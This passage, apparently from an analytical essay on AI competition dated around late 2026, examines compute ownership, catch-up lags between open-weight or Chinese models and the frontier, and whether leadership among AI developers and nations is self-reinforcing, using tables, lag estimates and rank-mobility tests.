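Subtracting a follower's equation from a leader's removes the common growth and leaves the one-gap equation, with *a* as the difference between their lasting advantages. A positive lambda would mean that larger owners grow faster. Lambda would be the net effect of the erosion of a hardware lead (lambda_h) and the extra hardware that large owners buy because they also earn more (mu).

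Nobody seems to have published this regression for AI compute, and it would be hard to do well with only about seven named owners and a few years of data. Errors in the starting figures would also bias lambda downward, because an owner whose compute Epoch underestimates at the start of a year appears to grow fast during it.

Lasting advantages are also hard to interpret, because they may themselves depend on a company's size. Google's own chips made up nearly four-fifths of the compute it added in 2025. If Google's skill at designing chips has nothing to do with its size, that skill is an outside advantage. But if designing chips is only profitable for a company that needs millions of them, the advantage is partly feedback from size. Telling the two apart would require differences in size that arose by chance. For example, heating problems delayed or cancelled some early orders of Nvidia's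 Blackwell racks, and one could check whether the buyers that lost more chips grew more slowly afterward.

### Most leading developers rent

The companies that own the most compute are not necessarily the ones that use it to build the best AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, which Epoch counts as the owners. Google and Meta own far more than their AI labs use, because Google rents out much of its compute and both need a lot to choose ads and content.

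Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and running finished models.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Mostly supplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
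| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its own data centers |

Google owned about nine times as much compute as SpaceX, but its AI lab used only about 2.6 times as much as SpaceX's lab. OpenAI, which owns almost no compute, was probably the largest user.

OpenAI's figure is fairly solid because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centers. Anthropic's is weaker, since it rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a rival, wrote for its own investors. The figures for DeepMind and Meta's lab depend on how their parent companies divide up their chips, which Epoch AI has to partly guess. DeepMind's share of Google's working fleet could be from 32 to 67 percent.

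The same documentation allows a crude version of the regression for three of these developers. During 2025, Anthropic's computing power grew 5.7-fold from 209,000 H100-equivalents, OpenAI's 4.5-fold from 384,000 and DeepMind's 3.8-fold from 420,000. The smaller a developer started, the faster it grew. A line fitted to the three points has a slope of about -0.5 a year, which would mean rapid catch-up.

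Three data points are far too few to rely on, and these are uncertain. DeepMind's starting figure has a 90 percent range of 214,000 to 775,000, wide enough to make it either the fastest-growing of the three or the slowest. The pattern in compute spending is milder. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's spending rose 2.4-fold, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, and Anthropic's rose 2.7-fold, from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion. Anthropic has kept gaining on OpenAI since. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year and that Anthropic's reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

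The compute gap between these two appears to be shrinking, even as the five largest owners extend their lead over everyone else. The shrinking gap is better evidence about competition between developers.

### What happens if two developers outgrow the supply

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together used less than half. The medians in the table above add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the 16 million that would have been running if chips take three months to install.

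The essay then describes a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic's compute keeps growing faster than the world's total. If they start with 20 percent between them and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five.

Supply may now be growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI finds that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the stock also grew 2.5-fold a year, the pair's share would rise from 20 to 80 percent in about three years.

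Once the leading AI companies use most of the world's compute, their share can't keep growing as it has. Either their compute grows only as fast as the total supply, or the world builds data centers much faster. For their compute to keep quadrupling, spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch thinks is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Epoch does not predict that AI progress would stop, since even flat spending adds chips and the chips keep improving.

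The gap between the pair and everyone else can widen faster each year even without feedback. In the version where the stock triples each year, the total and the pair's holdings both grow at constant rates, yet the log gap widens by 0.37 in the first year and by 1.14 in the fifth. Each year's total is fixed, so every chip the pair gains is one that nobody else can have, and everyone else's growth drops from 2.75-fold in the first year to 1.3-fold in the fifth. On a chart this would look just like runaway divergence, but the acceleration follows from assuming that the pair can keep outbidding everyone, which is what needs to be tested.

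The ceiling limits only the pair's combined lead over the rest of the world, so one of them could still grow at the other's expense.

### Compute across countries

The five largest owners of AI compute are all American, as are CoreWeave and SpaceX, and together these seven companies own about 78 percent of the world's total. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and their share had been falling. The seven American companies therefore own about fifteen times as much as all Chinese companies, a gap of 2.7 in natural logs.

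Smuggling could make the true gap much smaller. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. The high estimate would raise China's share to about 13 percent and cut the gap to sixfold. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The shares are based on the owner's nationality, so a Microsoft data center in Europe counts as American. Counting by location would be better for some questions, such as which government could seize the chips or cut off their power, but the location data are incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which maps individual sites, covered 44 percent of global AI compute in September 2026.

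### Is concentration a warning sign?

Scarcity is the best reason to worry about concentrated ownership of chips, because a developer that loses one supplier may not find another, and whoever already has chips decides who else can compete. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes estimates that the supply of tokens, the units of text that AI models process, is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. Chip rental prices rose by around 30 percent in early 2026. A shortage that affects everyone equally doesn't count as scarcity in Sytsma's model, but an owner of chips could make it unequal by serving its own lab first.

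Because of their size, the five largest buyers also pay about 5 to 10 percent less for Nvidia servers than smaller cloud companies do, which gets them 5 to 11 percent more chips for the same money. Their compute relative to everyone else's rose by 44 percent in seven quarters, so discounts can explain only a small part of that increase.

However, renting has let newcomers reach the frontier without owning hardware, and new owners have appeared too. CoreWeave had 53,000 AI chips at the end of 2023 and about 520,000 two years later. Nvidia invests in smaller cloud companies so that a few buyers do not dominate its sales, and in the quarter ending January 2026, customers outside the top five led its data center growth. The five largest owners also compete with one another, and four of them rent out compute.

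The top-five share may soon fall for reasons that have little to do with competition. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of Google-designed chips directly from Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom has also partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. If developers or investors own those chips, the top-five share will drop even though the same two developers are using them. The amounts are large enough to affect the share, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of these chips in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of all the AI computing power bought worldwide by the end of 2025.

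Whether owners will rent computing power to their rivals matters more for the regime than how much they own. A cloud company that kept its chips for its own lab while competitors went short would turn a hardware lead into a technology lead. So far, some owners are renting to rivals. Google rents compute to Anthropic, and in 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, one of its two main data centers. Epoch AI estimates the price at up to $15 billion a year, which includes part of the second center.

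## Are followers falling further behind the leading AI models?

A developer with less compute can still build a strong model by copying others or by using its chips more efficiently. Since mid-2024, the best Chinese models and the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, have mostly stayed three to ten months behind the frontier (the most capable models at the time). The lag has probably grown since early 2025. Even if the lag stays the same, the gap in what the models can do may widen, and the feedback coefficient concerns that gap.

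### How to read a lag from an index

A catch-up lag is how long a follower takes to reach a level of capability after the leader has reached it. Measuring the lag requires a scale that applies to both models. Many of the estimates below use Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single number.

A plain average of benchmark scores would be misleading because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI instead uses item response theory, a method psychologists developed for marking exams. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), explains that the method assigns each model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two, its difficulty and its slope. Difficulty is the capability a model needs to score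 50 percent, and slope is how steeply scores rise around that point.

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(-slope × (capability - difficulty)))

Epoch AI then finds the numbers that best reproduce all the known scores. It fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences on this scale are meaningful.

Epoch AI's data for April 2026 show how the same scores can be used to measure both a lag in time and a gap in points. On 20 April the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with an ECI of 151.6. The frontier had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. The best model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, a gap of about 6 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap grew to nearly 8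 points, but the lag grew by only three days, because the lag is the time since the frontier passed the follower's level.

### Three months or eight?

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since 2023, or 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For January to May 2026, the average was four months and 8 points. The increase is weak evidence that the gap is slowly widening. The 90 percent range for the first estimate runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and its average includes a period in 2024 when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model. Epoch also changed its method between the two estimates.

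A bigger issue is how close a follower must come to count as having caught up. For the 2026 estimate, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its benchmark data and recalculated every score. It counted an open model as level with an older leader if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. This rule is generous, and the average lag would be six months if the open model's main score had to be higher than the leader's. Eight points is also roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

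Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, with the maximum in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The average is twice the lag for open-weight models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the reason is that the open-weight group also includes American models such as Llama. The rest of the difference is probably because Epoch treated two models as equal in this comparison only if their scores were within one point.

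The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading models. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its nine tests before seeing the results, and two of them were not public.

Estimates for hacking and other cyber skills are similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months, using a cyber version of the ECI to compare Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. The two papers used different tests, so the higher October figure does not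 show that the gap widened again.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimates, putting Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind on 3 December 2026. A week earlier, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a Chinese lag of up to nine months.

| Period | Follower | Scale | Lag in months |
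|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to October 2025, average | Open-weight models | ECI | 3.5 |
| 2023 to end of 2025, average | Chinese models | ECI | 7 |
| January to May 2026, average | Open-weight models | ECI | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | 8 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | UK AISI's cyber tests | 4 to 7 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI, estimated by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
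| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, same source | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka's comparison | 3 |

The two rows for Kimi K3 cover the same week. The index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, at which Kimi K3 was unusually good. Switching indexes changed the estimate by more than Epoch's figures have changed in a year, so trends are meaningful only within one series.

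### Private tests show a longer lag

*How far behind are open models?* (2026) measures the lag between closed and open models separately on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, instead of combining them into an index. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 on 20 January 2025. Where these were the first closed and first open models to cross a threshold, the lag is 4.3 months.

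Based on about 110 such crossings, open models are four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The lag on both kinds was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The most likely reason the lag is longer on private benchmarks is that developers of open models tune them to public tests or fail to keep the test questions out of the training data. DeepSeek V4 fits the same pattern, with a lag of two months on the benchmarks its developer chose and eight months on CAISI's.

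Some of the study's biases make the lag look too long. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and has access to most of its problems. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. The first model to pass a threshold also tends to have been lucky, and closed models get more chances to be lucky because benchmarks usually test more of them. However, the lag in everyday work may be longer than any benchmark shows, because closed developers probably get more feedback from paying customers.

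Gaps in the data also required judgement. When a benchmark had not tested an important model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 decided whether to keep the data point, and the researchers overruled it only to restore points it had excluded. Many of the scores from 2023 and 2024 come from the developers themselves.

The study's most important result on divergence is that the gap has widened since January 2025. Two separate sets of benchmarks show this, which makes a fluke less likely. But measuring from January 2025 exaggerates the widening, because the gap was at its lowest point then. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one developer finds a major advance and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. January 2025 was the end of one such catch-up, and even that was partial. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier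 analysis of a single benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, found that no open model had matched o1-preview eleven months after its release.

### Looking backward and looking forward

All the lags so far are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. If both sides advance at the same steady pace, the two lags are equal. If the leader is faster, the forward lag is longer, because the follower has to cover the same distance at a lower speed.

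Forward lags are more useful for planning, but nobody can observe the current one, and recent ones are easy to underestimate. Of the thresholds that closed models crossed six months ago, we know the lag only for those that open models crossed in under six months. Open models have not yet crossed the others, so the average leaves out these longer lags. This is why *How far behind are open models?* assigns each lag to the date when the open model caught up.

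scaling01 estimated both for Kimi K3. Trend lines through the ECI scores of leading models gave a backward lag of about six months. Extending the Chinese trend line to the estimated level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April 2026, gave a forward lag of 11 months, with a range from 8.7 to 14.4. This suggests a widening gap, but it depends on a straight line continuing for eight months and on a converted score for Mythos Preview.

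### Why a leaderboard can show almost no gap

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual report, described the performance gap between the United States and China as "effectively closed". This was based on a 2.7 percent difference on a leaderboard where people read two anonymous answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A statistical model turns their choices into ratings similar to those used in chess.

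Top models are rated around 1,500, so a 2.7 percent gap is about 40 points. In a chess-style system, that means people would prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent figure itself has no meaning, because the zero point is arbitrary here too. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6 percent without changing any predictions.

A 56 percent preference for one model can also accompany a substantial difference in ability, because many everyday prompts are too easy to separate two good models. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), people preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5 mini around 56 percent of the time. The two models are 4.4 points apart on the ECI, over half the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026.

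Other reports of a vanishing gap have similar weaknesses. In July 2026, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that had found an average gap of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, put the gap at around 3 percent in October. Some of the narrowing may also come from the ceiling on test scores that Fogelson and colleagues identified.

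The leaderboards measure how well models answer ordinary prompts, which may be nearly all that matters to a company choosing a model to answer customers' emails. A follower that is good enough and cheap can take revenue from the leader. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one such leaderboard while costing 40 percent less. But near-parity on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of how large the technology gap in Sytsma's model is.

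### When a constant lag hides a growing gap

If capability grows at a steady percentage rate, the gap between leader and follower on a log scale equals the follower's lag multiplied by that growth rate. The same lag in months therefore means a bigger gap when progress is faster.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The longest horizon was about one hour in March 2025. It had doubled roughly every seven months for years, but METR reported in November 2026 that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

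| Lag | Leader's task length relative to the follower's, doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 4 months | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 7 months | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 10 months | 2.7-fold | 6.9-fold |

A follower four months behind could once handle tasks two-thirds as long as the leader's. At the current rate of progress, it can handle tasks less than half as long. To stay at two-thirds, it would have had to cut its lag to about two months.

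Lambda concerns the log gap, which can widen even when the lag stays constant. If something sped up every developer at once, such as a better chip on open sale, the log gap would stay the same and the lag would shrink, because everyone would cover the same distance faster. A lag that holds steady while progress accelerates therefore means that the leader speeds up first and the follower only later. The gap then widens, and it widens faster as it grows, as it would with a positive lambda. If the doubling time fell smoothly from seven months to 3.6 over two years and the lag never changed, the measured lambda would be about +0.33 a year. This would not prove that the lead was causing its own growth, since an outside advantage that grew over the same period could produce the same path.

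Whether the gap in task length has widened depends on the starting date. The Chinese lag of 14 months in May 2024 corresponds to a fourfold difference at the older rate of growth, and a lag of seven months corresponds to a 3.8-fold difference at today's faster rate. On this comparison, the lag halved but the gap barely changed. DeepSeek R1 was 4.3 months behind, which was a gap of about 1.5-fold at the time. Compared with that, any lag above 2.2 months today means a wider gap. Every 2026 reading in the earlier table is above 2.2 months except the one from the Artificial Analysis index.

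These conversions assume that lags on general indexes also hold for task length. There is little direct evidence on this. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models?* notes that METR last tested a Chinese model in November 2025, when Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a time horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from nine months earlier.

The choice of scale also matters. The average gap between open and closed models rose only from 7 to 8 ECI points. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time. None of these scales measures the productivity gap in Sytsma's model, because an AI model that can handle tasks twice as long does not necessarily produce twice as much.

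### What a lag leaves out

Every estimate above uses public release dates, but developers use their best models internally before selling them. Anthropic's staff had some version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. The company launched it for selected users in April and released Fable 5, a model of about the same capability, on 9 June. Measuring a follower's lag from Fable 5's release would therefore start three and a half months late, which is nearly as long as Epoch's estimate of the lag for open-weight models.

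Leaders and followers both hold models for a while before release, so comparing release dates biases the measured gap only by the difference between their delays. scaling01 guesses that American developers' more thorough safety testing adds about a month to theirs. The time before release matters most if unreleased models speed up research on their successors.

A single restricted model can also change the trend. Anthropic's ECI scores rose by 18.1 points a year without Mythos Preview and by 25 with it. Scores for Z.ai, the fastest-improving Chinese developer in the comparison, rose by 16.2 points a year. The gap between the two companies widens by about 2 or 9 points a year, depending on whether Mythos Preview is included.

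Backward-looking lags also leave out any level that the follower has not yet reached. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. The most severe kind of attack lets an intruder run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leaders.

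Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They count each of these patients as having survived at least that long, instead of dropping them. Treating thresholds that followers have not yet matched in the same way would give a less biased forward lag. It could also show whether followers are matching a smaller share of advances within a year. Nobody seems to have published this analysis for AI models.

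### Copying or spending?

A short lag could mean that technology spreads quickly from leaders to followers, or that followers spend enough to make the same discoveries themselves a little later. Only the first is diffusion, the force that pushes lambda_x below zero.

Distillation, the most direct form of copying, means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of text, although about 4 billion can be enough to distil DeepSeek R1. Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer match a broad set of abilities with several times less compute.

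Distillation has limits. Much smaller copies lose ability. R1 scored 71.5 percent on a test of graduate-level science, while distilled copies scored 62.1 percent with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 percent with 1.5 billion. A follower that only distils can't overtake the model it copies. A leader can also block distillation by restricting who uses its best models, so a lambda estimated while those models were on open sale might not hold afterwards. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the threats to Chinese developers.

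Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs, or when a rival learns that something is possible. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Epoch AI doubts that the spread of ideas favours followers much, since leaders also hire from their rivals and read open research.

By a rough calculation, followers perform as if they had about two to five times the compute they have. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If capability depended only on compute, and the leader's compute quadrupled every year as Anthropic's does, a follower with a tenth as much would be about 20 months behind. If each side also tripled its software efficiency every year through its own work, the lag would be 11 months. A real lag of seven months means that the follower performs as if it had between a quarter and a half of the leader's compute.

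That factor is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate for distillation, but it doesn't prove copying. Followers short of chips have a strong reason to become more efficient on their own, and tuning models to public benchmarks would shorten the apparent lag without making them as capable as their scores suggest.

The lag therefore depends on both how fast ideas spread and how much followers spend. Epoch AI suspects that the capability gap between American and Chinese developers has stayed fairly stable because the compute gap has too. If so, export controls could lengthen the lag, or a large Chinese subsidy could shorten it, without any change in how fast ideas spread. Gan's diffusion rate has the same weakness because it is based on estimates of the lag.

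Separating the effects of copying and spending on followers' progress would require a change that affects only one of them. A crackdown on distillation could provide one if it cut off some followers and not others, without changing what they spend. If developers that had relied on Claude's answers then slowed relative to rivals that had similar compute but had never used those answers, the difference would measure how much of the developers' progress had come from copying.

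## What does it mean when the same firms and nations stay on top?

On its own, a long run in first place is weak evidence that a lead is self-reinforcing, because two developers can keep the same order for years while the gap between them shrinks, holds steady or grows. Rankings are more useful for telling runaway divergence from stabilization when combined with how fast firms and nations near the top grow compared with everyone else.

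Rank mobility is how often the units in a ranking change places over a set period. Tenure, the simplest measure, is how long a leader keeps first place. Top-five survival is the chance that a member of the top five is still there a year later. Rank correlation compares two whole rankings of the same *n* units:

rank correlation = 1 - 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) / (*n* × (*n*² - 1))

The rank correlation between the old and new orders is 1 if no firm or nation changes places, around 0 if the new order is unrelated to the old one, and -1 if the order reverses.

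### Who has held the frontier

Epoch AI's dated scores on its capabilities index (ECI) show which company had the best released model at any time since GPT-4 came out.

| Company in first place | Leading models | From | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
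| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 to GPT-5 Pro | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | at least 65 |

By June 2026, OpenAI had led on 1,020 of 1,183 days, or 86 percent. Rivals took first place four times and held it for an average of 41 days.

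Time at the top looks much shorter when measured by model instead of by company. Epoch AI finds that no model since GPT-4 has led for more than 98 days, and the median lead has been about seven weeks. But in eight of the 17 changes at the top, OpenAI was replacing its own model, so the short leads partly reflect how often developers release new models.

Some of the changes in the lead may not be real. Epoch recalculates the index as it adds benchmarks. An earlier version put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead of Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, and the later version puts Fable 5 ahead by 0.8. Both margins are small compared with the 90 percent range around each score, which spans about six points. The table also leaves out restricted models such as Mythos Preview. Including it would probably make Anthropic's latest lead start about two months earlier.

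By November, Anthropic and OpenAI were level. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names them as the top two models on the ECI. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on a rival index.

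There has been more movement lower down. These are the developers with the five best models at yearly intervals:

| Date | Top five, best first |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI, Google, Meta |
| September 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, Google |
| September 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Google, Alibaba, Anthropic |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Google, Alibaba |

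Eleven of 15 top-five members were still in the top five a year later, a survival rate of 73 percent. Shuffling nine developers at random every year would give 56 percent, so persistence was only moderate. xAI missed fifth place in 2026 by 0.3 points. Mistral fell much further, from fourth in 2024 to thirteenth in 2026.

Rank correlation was less steady. For the seven highest-ranked developers of September 2024, it was 0.07 over the following year, so the old order was almost useless for predicting the new one. For the same seven over the next year, it was 0.75. In September 2024 all seven were within 5.4 points of each other, less than the uncertainty in a typical score, and a year later they were spread over 17 points. Wide gaps make an order harder to disturb, so rank correlation partly reflects existing inequality, and the increase alone does not show that the ranking had begun to freeze.

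### Revenue ranks changed too

The leader in revenue changed as well. At the start of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was five or six times Anthropic's. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks each company's run rate, its recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. Its figures imply that the ratio had fallen to about 2.3 by the end of 2025. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was ahead, with a run rate of $65 billion against just over $40 billion for OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic's actual sales passed OpenAI's in the second quarter.

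Anthropic's new lead over OpenAI then shrank from around 60 percent in the summer to about 16 percent. Its run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) put OpenAI's at about $70 billion in late November. The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter.

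Google is hard to place in this ranking because it sells much of its AI inside other products, such as search, advertising and cloud services. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in about $400 billion in 2025, so counting all revenue would put it first throughout.

A change of leader is more informative than a long lead. If lambda is positive and nothing else affects the gap, a follower can never pass the leader. Anthropic passed the leader from far behind, helped by demand for its coding agents. Either a revenue lead between these two companies does little to widen itself, or Anthropic had an outside advantage big enough to overcome the feedback.

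But while the two were changing places, their combined run rate was growing fast. According to calculations by You and Bye, it tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

### Nations, and some base rates

Epoch AI finds that every model at the ECI frontier since 2023 came from the United States, although its data list Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and Britain. The leading country stayed the same, but China's lag changed greatly. Chinese developers held none of the top five places in 2024, one in 2025 and two in 2026.

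It is normal for the same nations to stay on top. The United States has had the world's largest economy, measured at market exchange rates, for as long as the World Bank has published figures, yet its share of world output fell from about 40 percent in 1960 to about a quarter today. Fast growth is much less persistent than rank. *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (Easterly, Kremer, Pritchett and Summers, 1993) found that the correlation between a country's growth in one decade and the next was only about 0.1 to 0.3, so a country that has just pulled ahead usually doesn't keep growing unusually fast.

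Exceptional profits also tend to fade. Geroski and Jacquemin (1988), in *The Persistence of Profits*, followed large firms in Britain, France and West Germany. On average, 40 to 50 percent of the gap between a firm's profit and the norm remained after one year, though some firms stayed above the norm for good. By these rates, OpenAI's three years mostly in front is a fairly long lead for a firm, while three years of American leadership is unremarkable for a nation.

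### Five firms, three futures

Suppose five firms have sizes of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Over ten years, every log gap between them halves in a stabilizing regime and doubles in a runaway one. The firms stay in the same order in both regimes, so all three measures of rank mobility give the same results.

In a third case, five firms start with sizes of 12, 10, 4, 2 and 1. The largest firm grows by 25 percent and the second-largest by 80 percent, so they swap places each year. The other three grow by 20 percent a year.

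| | Stabilizing | Runaway | Swapping leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of leader in ten years | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Rank correlation from year to year | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Top two's share at the start | 77% | 77% | 76% |
| Top two's share after ten years | 61% | 94% | 97% |

The case with the most competition for first place ends with the highest concentration. Someone watching only the leaders would see a healthy contest and miss that the other three firms were disappearing. OpenAI and Anthropic could be two such leaders.

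### A test that uses growth by rank

The mathematician Robert Fernholz developed models of the stock market in which a company's growth depends on its rank. The economist Ricardo Fernholz extended the approach to wealth and banks. These models give an exact condition for a stable distribution.

For each rank, take the average yearly growth in log size of whichever unit holds that rank, and subtract the average growth of all units. Call the result for rank *k* alpha_k. Then add the alphas from the top down. The distribution is stable only if

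alpha_1 + alpha_2 + ... + alpha_k < 0 for every *k* from 1 to *n* - 1

In other words, the units above any cutoff must grow more slowly on average than the whole group, counting each unit equally whatever its size.

The two firms that swap places show why every cut-off matters. The firm in first place grows about 5 percentage points a year slower than average in log terms, so the market looks stable at the first cut-off. But the top two together have a running total of +0.27, which fails the test, because they are pulling away from the other firms while trading first place.

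Volatility, meaning the chance ups and downs of individual units, does not decide whether the condition holds. It affects how far apart the units end up:

average log gap between rank *k* and the next = variance of yearly shocks to that gap / (-4 × running total at *k*)

If the yearly shocks to a gap have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the running total is -0.05, the average gap is 0.45, a lead of 57 percent. Doubling the standard deviation raises the average gap to 1.8, a sixfold lead. The average gap also grows as the running total gets closer to zero, and at zero there is no finite average.

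Concentration can rise because large units have become less likely to fall back or because luck has become more important, and a rising market share alone does not show which. Fernholz and Koch (2016) separated the two causes in *Why Are Big Banks Getting Bigger?*. American bank-holding companies, which own banks and related businesses, had become more concentrated because the largest were falling back toward the rest more slowly, even though their volatility had decreased.

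### What the test gives for AI developers

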